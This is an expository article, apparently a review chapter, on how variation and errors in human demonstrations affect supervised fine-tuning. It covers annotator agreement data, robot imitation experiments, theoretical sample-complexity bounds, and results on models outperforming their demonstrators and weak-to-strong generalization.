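Some crowdsourced datasets record which worker gave each label, so researchers can compare each worker's labels with trusted "gold" labels. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev et al., 2026) uses several of these datasets to test a method that learns which workers to trust, and reports how much the workers vary. In WikiAttack, 4,048 workers judged whether comments on Wikipedia discussion pages were personal attacks, and their agreement with the gold labels ranged from 0.09 to 1.00. In Sent-Polarity, 203 workers classified sentences from film reviews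 as positive or negative, and their accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.98. In WikiToxicity, 4,301 workers chose among three labels, and their agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.94.

Tossing a coin would give about 0.50 on a question with two possible labels, so someone who scores 0.09 has either labelled very few comments or is getting them wrong systematically, perhaps by misreading the instructions. The extremes also don't describe the typical worker. A fourth dataset, GoEmotions, had 82 trained raters, whom Ghiasvand and colleagues describe as homogeneous in quality. Most companies that buy demonstrations presumably use raters more like these than like an open crowd, but careful hiring does not remove the problem. *Llama 2* found that different annotation vendors led to "markedly different" performance in the trained model.

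The best controlled experiment on how demonstrators' skill affects a cloned policy comes from robotics. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a collection of datasets and code. Six people steered simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Each provided 50 successful demonstrations per task, though the weakest operators took longer. The researchers trained policies on different subsets of the demonstrations and measured how often the robot succeeded. In the "Can" task, the robot moves a drinks can to a bin. In "Square", it fits a square nut onto a rod, which takes much more precision. "Plain" cloning looks only at the current situation, while the version with memory also takes earlier ones into account.

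| Demonstrations (number) | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair (100) | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate pair (100) | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced pair (100) | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs (200) | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced and adequate pairs (200) | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
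| One experienced operator (200) | 95.3% | 100% | 78.7% | 84.0% |

With plain cloning, the policy trained on the experienced pair succeeded at Square more than twice as often as the one trained on the inexperienced pair. But whether weak demonstrations hurt performance depends on the learning method. Adding the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered plain cloning's success rate on Square from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the version with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. In the last row, training on 200 demonstrations from one experienced person gave a higher success rate on Square than any mixture. That person was skilled and also had a single style, so the table can't separate the two effects.

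Mandlekar and colleagues also tested the effect of determinism. Their standard policy with memory could assign probability to several quite different movements. When they replaced it with a deterministic policy on the data from all six operators, the success rate fell by 58% in relative terms on a task where two arms pass a hammer between them.

Another of their results suggests that a remedy that works on simulated demonstrators' mistakes may fail on human ones. BCQ, a reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets, uses rewards to tell better actions from worse ones. On the Can task, it beat plain cloning by 75.3% to 64.7% with mixed-quality demonstrations produced by a program, but lost by 62.7% to 86.0% with demonstrations from the six people.

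Each group had only two people, so the exact gaps could reflect individual quirks. The reported rates also come from the best version of each policy during training, so they are somewhat inflated. Robotics researchers still use the six-operator data as a hard test, for example in *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) and *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026).

### What agreement over comparisons can show

Most measurements of human consistency in language-model training concern choices between two answers. In the InstructGPT project, the screened labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed more often, 77.3% of the time.

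Agreement also depends on the question asked. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of annotators judged model answers to 119 prompts. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but only 72% on which of two answers was better, with half credit given when only one of them called a tie. In the summarisation project, labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same model, to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

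These figures are only indirect evidence about written demonstrations. Two people can disagree over a comparison because both answers are almost equally good, in which case either would do as a demonstration. Writing also differs from judging, because a writer has to recall and organise facts but can avoid a topic they are unsure of, while a judge has to assess whatever the model produced. Bai and colleagues expected good writers to be good judges too, so they chose their crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, but this led to the 63% agreement with researchers that they call poor. An agreement rate of 73% therefore doesn't mean that 27% of demonstrations are bad. The true share could be much lower or, if people make the same errors, higher.

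### Is disagreement information or error?

One argument for keeping disagreement between annotators is that it is more common on open-ended tasks. Lyu and colleagues collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of model answers from 16 screened annotators, and measured how often one person's choice matched the majority of the other three. The rate was 74.3% for reasoning about numbers and 73.8% for extracting facts from a text, but 62.6% for brainstorming and 59.5% for open questions. Random choices would have matched about 48% of the time. Careless annotators would presumably be careless on every task, so the extra disagreement on open-ended tasks probably comes from people valuing different things.

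The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition asked teams to predict, in separate tasks, how the labels for an item would be distributed and how a particular person would label it. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The overall winning entry, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), gave a language model examples of each person's earlier labels. Cutting these to a single example made its predictions of individual labels worse on all four datasets, with the average error rising from 0.156 to 0.185 for sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 for paraphrases. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects stable differences between people rather than random slips.

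But stable differences aren't necessarily legitimate, since someone who has misunderstood the instructions is also predictable. On the irony dataset, the largest, the winning system's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. Most of the disagreement in that dataset remained unexplained, and much of it could well be noise.

The argument that disagreement is mostly error is strongest when the answer can be checked. The broken links and inconsistent summaries were wrong no matter how many people approved of them. Even in Lyu and colleagues' numerical tasks, about a quarter of the choices differed from the majority, though two correct answers can still differ in style.

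A common response to disagreement is to delete the disputed items. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 10–13% of items with the widest disagreement, a chance-corrected measure of agreement rose from 0.43–0.48 to at least 0.70. They consider the remaining data high quality, but removing the items people disagree on most is bound to raise agreement, whether those items were badly judged or had two good answers. Their results also suggest that few items are inherently ambiguous, since only about a quarter of the items disputed in one format were also disputed in the other.

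A better way to separate errors from legitimate variation in demonstrations is to ask whether anything outside the group of annotators can show that an answer is wrong. Calculations and links can be tested, and answers that fail should be removed even if most people would have written them. There is no such test for choosing between two sound ways to plan a weekend, and deleting one only makes the data look more deterministic than people are. Many answers contain both kinds of choice. For example, instructions for boiling an egg may recommend a runny yolk, which is a matter of taste, but fail to account for altitude, which is an error.

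## What can theory guarantee when the demonstrator varies or errs?

Theory can guarantee that a model trained with the log loss earns almost as much reward as its demonstrator, even if the demonstrator varies and makes mistakes. The guarantee requires a model that could reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and requires far more data when the demonstrator's answers differ in quality. It only limits how much worse the model is than the demonstrator, so the model will still perform poorly if the demonstrator does.

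### Horizon, realizability and Hellinger distance

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, proves the main results on behaviour cloning with the log loss. It defines the shortfall as the average total reward of the demonstrator, called the expert, minus that of the trained policy. The expert can be any policy, including a suboptimal one.

The horizon, $H$, is the number of actions in one attempt at a task, or the number of tokens in the answer for a model that writes token by token. The horizon matters because one wrong action can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, which is why Pomerleau added shifted camera images to his driving data.

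Training picks one policy from a set of candidates, $\Pi$. For a neural network, the set contains one policy for every setting of the weights. Realizability is the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is in the set. This means some setting of the weights must reproduce the demonstrator's probabilities exactly, including the probabilities of mistakes, but the demonstrator doesn't have to be good.

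The squared Hellinger distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_i\left(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\right)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 when they match and 2 when they have no outcome in common. If demonstrators suggest nuts and apricots equally often, a model that says nuts 90% of the time and apricots 10% is at a squared distance of 0.21 from them. If the model never says apricots, the distance rises only to 0.59, while the forward KL divergence becomes infinite.

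Under realizability, the candidate with the lowest log loss on $n$ demonstrations satisfies

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates, and the distance compares whole answers rather than single tokens. This holds for deterministic and stochastic demonstrators alike. They differ in how much reward a given distance can cost.

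### Why a varying demonstrator costs more data

Suppose the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a prompt and the model gives it with probability $q$. The squared distance is then $(1-\sqrt q)^2+(1-q)=2(1-\sqrt q)$, which is never less than $1-q$, the probability that the model gives a different answer. If total reward lies between 0 and $R$, a different answer can lose at most $R$, so a small squared distance means an equally small shortfall. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues obtain

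$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear in this bound. Earlier analyses counted wrong steps and then multiplied by $H$, because an early error could spoil everything after it. Foster and colleagues count attempts that contain any deviation, so an attempt that goes wrong at the third token counts as one failure and loses at most $R$. Length can still matter indirectly, because longer tasks may offer more total reward or need a larger set of candidates.

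Now suppose the demonstrator gives the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, while the model is right 40% of the time. The squared distance is only 0.01, but the shortfall is 0.10, its square root. The bound for stochastic experts therefore has an extra term that shrinks more slowly:

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R\,\ln n\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

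(The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors.) The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's choices differ in the reward they lead to. It is the average squared difference between the expected reward after the chosen action and the mean expected reward over the expert's possible actions, summed over all steps. It is zero for a deterministic expert, but also for one who varies only between equally good actions. Differences in wording or approach therefore increase the bound only if they change the expected reward.

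Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, give a simple example of why no method can avoid this data requirement. One of two answers is right, and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time, say 52%. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so a learner must identify the more common answer to come within 1 percentage point of the demonstrator. Doing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 demonstrations. If the demonstrator is right 50.2% of the time and the learner must come within 0.1 percentage points, it takes about 170,000, which is a hundred times as many demonstrations for ten times the precision.

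Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For every learning method, even with only two candidate policies, there is a task on which the method's shortfall is on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ with probability at least one in eight. This holds even if the method can query the expert during training.

The number of demonstrations needed can also grow faster with task length when the expert varies. Suppose each step earns up to one point and the total shortfall must stay below a fixed number of points. Doubling the task's length roughly doubles the number of demonstrations needed from a deterministic expert, but may quadruple the number needed from a stochastic one. If the whole answer instead gets a single mark between 0 and 1, the mark's variance cannot exceed 1, so neither bound grows with length unless the set of candidates does.

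Foster and colleagues used trained networks rather than people as demonstrators in their experiments. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the experts always took their preferred action, and the shortfall did not grow as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. The shortfall did grow with length in the language task, where one small transformer imitated another at closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the task, since longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy.

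### Optimality without determinism

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat a whole answer as one action with a reward between 0 and 1. Under realizability, they bound the shortfall of the policy with the lowest log loss in two cases:

$$\text{optimal demonstrator: } \frac{6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{any demonstrator: } \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

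With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the shortfall is at most about 0.01 for an optimal demonstrator and about 0.10 for an arbitrary one. Lowering the bound for an arbitrary demonstrator to 0.01 would take about a million demonstrations.

The optimal demonstrator in this result can vary as much as they like. A model that mixes their correct answers in the wrong proportions loses no reward. It loses reward only by giving answers that the demonstrator never gives, and all the probability it spends on those counts towards the squared distance. Together, the two papers give this picture:

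| Demonstrator | Bound shrinks in proportion to | Data for a tenfold smaller bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same optimal answer | $1/n$ | 10 times as much |
| Varies among optimal answers | $1/n$ | 10 times as much |
| Always gives the same answer, sometimes a wrong one | $1/n$ | 10 times as much |
| Varies between better and worse answers | $1/\sqrt n$ | 100 times as much |

The third row is less encouraging than it looks, because the model can quickly learn a wrong answer. If every demonstrator gives the sea-level time for boiling an egg in the Andes, the model will quickly learn that time, even though it is too short at high altitude.

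The demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect for the learner to get most of the benefit. Joshi and colleagues also give a bound whose slow term is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$, where $\Delta$ is how far the demonstrator's average reward falls below that of the best possible answers. When $\Delta$ is 0.01, this term is a tenth as large as when $\Delta$ is 1, its maximum.

### How maximum likelihood can fail on correct demonstrations

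Minimising the log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training answers. The bounds above depend on the number of candidate policies being limited. Joshi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption because it means modelling how particular demonstrators write their solutions rather than what makes a solution correct. They assume instead that the true standard of correctness belongs to a small, known set, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

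Under that assumption, maximum likelihood can fail even when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a hotel wants a model to answer guests' emails, and each reply is in English or French. Of two candidate standards, the strict one accepts only English and the lenient one accepts both languages. The strict standard is the true one, so every demonstration is in English.

The natural candidates are all the policies that are always correct under at least one of the standards. Since everything is correct under the lenient standard, these include a policy that writes English for each email in the training set and French for all others. This policy gives every demonstration a probability of 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood, yet it is wrong on every new email. If 10,000 demonstrations come from a million equally common emails, it is right at most 1% of the time. A policy that always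 writes English is always right but has the same likelihood, so maximizing likelihood gives no reason to choose it over the first.

Allowing only one policy per standard, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that standard accepts, may not fix this. Suppose a narrow standard accepts 100 answers and a broad one accepts 101, with only one answer in common. The broad standard is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. The narrow policy gives that answer with probability 1/100 and the broad policy with probability 1/101, so the narrow policy has the higher likelihood no matter how many demonstrations there are, even though it is right only 1% of the time under the true standard.

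The two policies are not equally likely in this case, so breaking ties differently would not help. But neither policy matches a demonstrator who always repeats one answer, so realizability fails. A language model could learn to repeat that answer, so the example shows a problem with rigid models of the demonstrator more than with SFT.

### Assuming a simple standard instead of a simple demonstrator

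Joshi and colleagues show that, for optimal demonstrators, assuming a small set of standards is weaker than assuming a small set of demonstrators. A small set of demonstrators always yields an equally small set of standards, because each demonstrator defines a standard that counts as correct any answer that demonstrator sometimes gives. But even one standard allows an enormous number of demonstrators. If a prompt has ten correct answers, a demonstrator might use any of 1,023 selections of them, and the selection can change from prompt to prompt.

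Earning reward can be much easier than predicting the demonstrator. In the extreme case where every answer to every prompt is correct, a learner gets full reward without any data. But if the supply of new prompts is unlimited, no number of demonstrations is enough to predict which answers a particular demonstrator would choose.

Their alternative learner keeps a weight for every candidate standard. With demonstrations that are always correct, it works as follows:

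1. Every standard starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each prompt, the learner adds up the weights of the standards that accept each answer, and gives the answer with the highest total.
3. It then sees the demonstration and discards every standard that rejects it. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of those that reject its own answer.

In the hotel example, both standards accept English and only one accepts French, so the learner writes English from the first email on.

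The learner never finds out whether its answers were right, but it can make only a few mistakes. The standards that accept its answer have at least as much total weight as those that accept the demonstrated one, so the learner discards at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises. The learner never discards the true standard, and it doubles that standard's weight with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes, the true standard has weight $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total. That total equals the number of standards, so with a million standards the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many prompts it gets.

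To handle flawed demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues use smaller adjustments instead of discarding and doubling. They also turn the procedure into an ordinary training method. It goes through the data once, then answers each new prompt using the weights from a randomly chosen point in that run. With a million standards, 10,000 optimal demonstrations and a 5% probability of failure, their bound on the shortfall is below 0.04. For arbitrary demonstrators, the bound is above 0.5, which is almost no guarantee.

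The method is also impractical in its basic form because it needs time and memory for every candidate standard, and the number of standards grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the network that represents them. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for fine-tuning language models as an open problem.

### Two answers instead of one

The slow rate for flawed demonstrators disappears if the learner may return two answers and only the better one counts. In Chakraborty and Ma's example, the learner no longer has to find out which answer is slightly more common, because it can return both. They prove this in general for a finite set of standards and any demonstrator. When the learner returns $k \ge 2$ answers, the shortfall is at most

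$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{3\ln|\mathcal R|}{\ln k}+3\ln\frac1\delta+1\right)$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of standards. For a million standards, 10,000 demonstrations, a 5% probability of failure and two answers, that is 0.007.

The comparison favors the learner because it sets the better of the learner's two answers against a single answer from the demonstrator. It also requires a way to tell which answer is better, which is realistic for code with tests but much less so for medical advice to a layperson.

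### When the set of standards is infinite or wrong

The results of Joshi and colleagues do not cover infinite sets of standards, such as those represented by continuous weights. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that demonstrations can be much less informative than other kinds of feedback when the set is infinite. In one example, there are three possible answers. All but one of the candidate standards accept answer 1 on every prompt, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the prompt. The remaining standard accepts 2 and 3, but not 1, on every prompt.

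A complete list of the correct answers to one prompt would show the learner which kind of standard is true, and it could then give the same correct answer every time. Being told whether one of its own answers is correct would also be enough. But if the demonstrator never happens to use answer 1, no number of demonstrations will show the learner whether answer 1 is always right or always wrong.

Even where learning from demonstrations is possible, it can require many of them. If prompts have up to $\ell$ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed for the hardest sets of standards grows like $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. With three correct answers, halving the error rate can take about eight times as many demonstrations, compared with about twice as many examples when each example lists all the correct answers.

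The situation is worse if none of the candidate standards is exactly right. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that answers prompts one after another and sees one correct answer each time. Even with only three candidate standards, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best standard can grow in proportion to the number of prompts.

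Joshi and colleagues have a guarantee for arbitrary demonstrations, but Pour and colleagues object to how it measures success. It can score the learner by whichever standard accepts the most demonstrations, and that may be a very lax standard that also accepts many wrong answers. This matters for human data, where people may disagree about what counts as a good answer and no single standard fits them all.

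### Competing with the demonstrator's better self

All the guarantees so far compare the model with the demonstrator, errors included. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how to match the demonstrator without the errors. In its setup, random noise replaces the intended action with probability $\eta$ at each step. The paper shows that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from a fixed set grows roughly like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% per token, this factor is about 150 for a 500-token answer and about 23,000 for a 1,000-token one.

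The reason is that long demonstrations without a slip are rare. Only about 0.7% of the 500-token answers would have none, so the data contain few examples of the later parts of a clean answer. This is probably too pessimistic for human writing, because a person who mistypes a word usually carries on with the same argument, and the rest of the answer is still useful.

The learner avoids this exponential growth if it writes its own answers and asks the noisy demonstrator at every step what they would do next. The number of rounds then grows at most with the square of the answer's length. This result assumes that the learner knows the rate and type of noise, although Sriraman and colleagues also cover unknown noise when the clean demonstrator is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions. The result is consistent with that of Foster and colleagues, whose learner aims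 to imitate the demonstrator, slips included.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea with models as demonstrators. A small transformer had to add 31 numbers step by step and give the remainder after division by 7. With clean demonstrations, SFT learned fastest. In the noisy version, each token had a 20% chance of being random until the first error, and every later token was random. SFT learned nothing, even after more than a million examples, while the new method reached perfect accuracy. Asking for the next token at every step is much easier with a model than with a person, so the new method suits model demonstrators best.

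### What carries over to fine-tuning a language model

The numerical guarantees do not apply directly to real networks, which have far too many possible settings. With 7 billion parameters of 32 bits each, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies is about 155 billion. The bound for optimal demonstrators would require about 90 trillion demonstrations for a shortfall of 0.01. InstructGPT did well with about 13,000 prompts, so fine-tuning must be searching a much smaller range of policies than the count suggests. For simpler infinite sets of policies, Foster and colleagues replace the count with a better measure of complexity. For example, when policies are linear in $d$ features, the squared distance shrinks roughly like $d/n$. A useful guarantee for SFT would need a similarly small measure for changes to a pretrained transformer.

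The hotel example doesn't transfer directly either. It shows that a bad policy can have the highest likelihood, but not that gradient descent will find it. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 10,000 English replies will almost certainly answer the next email in English, since all prompts share the same weights. This is due to pretraining and the way the weights generalise, not to the likelihood.

Realizability is doubtful for human demonstrators, who may look things up or know facts that the model lacks. The effect of a mismatch depends on how one measures it. Foster and colleagues show that if some candidate is close to the demonstrator over whole answers, by a strict measure, the shortfall grows only by about $R$ times the mismatch. If the candidates are close only in their average error per step, and training minimises the number of wrong steps, the shortfall can grow by $RH$ times the mismatch.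 A small error rate per token therefore doesn't guarantee a good long answer.

The distinction between varied wording and varied quality carries over better. If a company assigns prompts at random to equally good writers, their differences in style do not make the bound shrink more slowly as demonstrations are added. If the writers differ in skill, the slow row of the table applies to their pooled answers, and reducing the shortfall tenfold can take a hundred times as many demonstrations.

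## Can a model trained on flawed demonstrations outperform its demonstrators?

A model can outperform all of its demonstrators, most simply by always giving their most common answer. This works when the demonstrators make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same mistake, the model repeats it every time. A pretrained model can also outperform a weak teacher by drawing on what it learned in pretraining, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from models trained on other models' outputs.

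### Why an exact copy cannot beat the best demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word "transcendence" for a model that earns a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. They begin by proving that copying alone can't achieve it. Suppose $k$ demonstrators each write an equal share of the answers to every prompt, and demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model is the average of these distributions. If answer $y$ has reward $r(y)$ and demonstrator $i$ earns $R_i$ on average, the model earns

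$$\sum_y r(y)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \sum_y r(y)\,p_i(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i$$

The first step only changes the order of the sums. The result is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three demonstrators earn 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the copy earns 0.7.

The proof assumes that answers are sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every prompt. If either condition fails, a model can outperform its demonstrators.

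### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose two people answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" many times. One says Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. The other says Melbourne 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. A model that copies both of them equally has these probabilities at different temperatures:

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
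| Temperature 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Each person is wrong more often than right, but near temperature zero the model is almost always right. The wrong answers are spread across different cities, while the correct answers all name the same one, so choosing the most likely answer works like counting votes. If the model had copied only the first person, a low temperature would have made it say Sydney every time.

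A model can outperform its demonstrators if the correct answer is more common in their demonstrations than any single wrong answer, even if it isn't the majority. Zhang and colleagues consider specialists who are right in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists, ten equal areas and ten possible answers, a model that learns the distribution of their answers gives the right answer to any question a probability of 19% and each wrong answer 9%. Each specialist is right only 19% of the time overall, but the model makes no mistakes if it always picks the most likely answer. The same reasoning applies to a single demonstrator whose errors are spread evenly over the possible answers.

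### Chess players rated 1000 and a model rated 1500

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with public records of human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained several models of 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game. They trained each model only on games between players rated below a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. To measure each model's strength, they had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

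At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1, they did not outperform the players in their training data in this way. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. According to Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by only 2.2 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually sound.

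After about 15 moves, most games reach a position that no other game in the data contains, so the model has only one recorded move and can't take a literal vote. It has to treat similar positions alike and combine the moves different people made in them. The same is true in SFT, where most prompts come with a single answer.

The third model may have failed because better players share more of their errors, which voting can't remove. Zhang and colleagues found that the entropy of people's moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three rating limits, and entropy alone can't distinguish varied errors from varied good moves. Zhang and colleagues also stress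 that the method removes errors, and that they have no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

Now return to boiling an egg in the Andes. Suppose the correct time has a reward of 1, a slightly short time 0.8 and the sea-level time 0. Of the demonstrators' answers, 30% are correct, 10% slightly short and 60% the sea-level time. The average reward depends on the temperature:

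| Temperature | Correct (reward 1) | Slightly short (0.8) | Sea level (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes the model worse than its demonstrators and makes the right answer harder to find. Someone who draws five answers at temperature 1 has an 83% chance of seeing the correct time at least once and could identify it by testing the eggs, but near temperature zero all five answers are the same wrong one.

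A wrong answer can also be the most common one when most demonstrators are right. If 40% give the same wrong answer and the other 60% split evenly between three correct ones, each correct answer gets only 20%. Language models are prone to this problem because they choose one token at a time, and correct answers that begin with different words split the probability between them. Sampling many answers and choosing the most common conclusion avoids the problem when conclusions are easy to compare, as in arithmetic.

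Disagreements between demonstrators don't reveal an error they all share. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for a student that learns by linear regression from several imperfect supervisors. If every supervisor's estimate is 2 degrees too high, their estimates match those of unbiased supervisors in a place 2 degrees warmer. The paper constructs two such cases in which the data are identical but a different supervisor deserves more weight. Telling these cases apart requires some correct labels. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their differences relate to what is unknown, not on the size of the student.

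### Demonstrators who answer what they know

The other condition in the proof was that everyone is equally likely to answer every prompt. Suppose a cook and a gardener are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. Over an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each writes half the answers in each field, a model that copies them also scores 70%. But if each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, the model scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$, even at temperature 1.

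*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill selection" and tests it with simulated experts, each right about some facts and wrong about others. The researchers used software to generate paragraphs of these experts' beliefs about fictional people and places, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on them. In a test of voting, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose its most likely token, but only about 20% when it sampled at temperature 1.

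In a second test, experts specialised in different topics and wrote less about the facts they were likely to get wrong. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model did better the more strictly the experts kept to their specialities. With this kind of specialisation, a model can still learn the correct fact when a misconception is widespread, provided that the people who hold the misconception seldom write about it. For SFT, this suggests sending each prompt to a demonstrator who knows the subject.

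Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first fact needed and another knew the second. Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model, got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Combining knowledge is therefore possible but harder than voting. All these experts were simulated, with errors the researchers designed, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well real demonstrators would complement each other.

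### Weak teachers and strong students

The chess models learned everything from their demonstrators, but a pretrained language model already has many capabilities, so demonstrations may only need to show it what the task is. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests this by training a strong model on a weak model's labels and checking whether it outperforms its teacher. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could score 70%, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 65%. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward models.

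*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for a student outperforming its teacher. The student may be able to represent the task better, it may have stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), or training may stop before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. For example, when a student fits a straight line to the teacher's labels, random scatter around the true line mostly averages out, but if all the labels shift upwards, the fitted line shifts with them. Li and Cai give an example in which two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the teachers' largest error and 6 when it can.

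The student may also have knowledge the teacher lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this difference in knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. On this explanation, the student's gain depends on how similar the two models are as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

Beating the teacher can be a low bar, however. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained large models on the multiple-choice answers of small ones. They also trained a small network to judge from the teacher's internal activations whether each answer was right, and used it to filter the data. The average accuracies were:

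| | OLMo2-13B as student | Qwen3-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before fine-tuning | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student after unfiltered labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student after filtered labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student after correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Both students were far better than their teachers before training began, so the useful comparison is with training on correct labels. The teachers' unfiltered labels gave OLMo2-13B only 12% of the gain that correct labels would have given, but gave Qwen3-14B 87%. The filtered results look nearly perfect, but they relied on a filter that had learned from correct labels on a different test.

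Weak teachers do more damage when their errors are systematic. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had trained on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed one such difference. For example, a teacher might learn to recognise cows mostly from pictures of pastures, then label pictures in which far more of the cows stand on sand. If the share of unusual backgrounds differs enough between the two sets, the student may not improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for biased weak labels in general. In its regression model, a student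 trained briefly on such labels does not reach the correct function, however much data there is.

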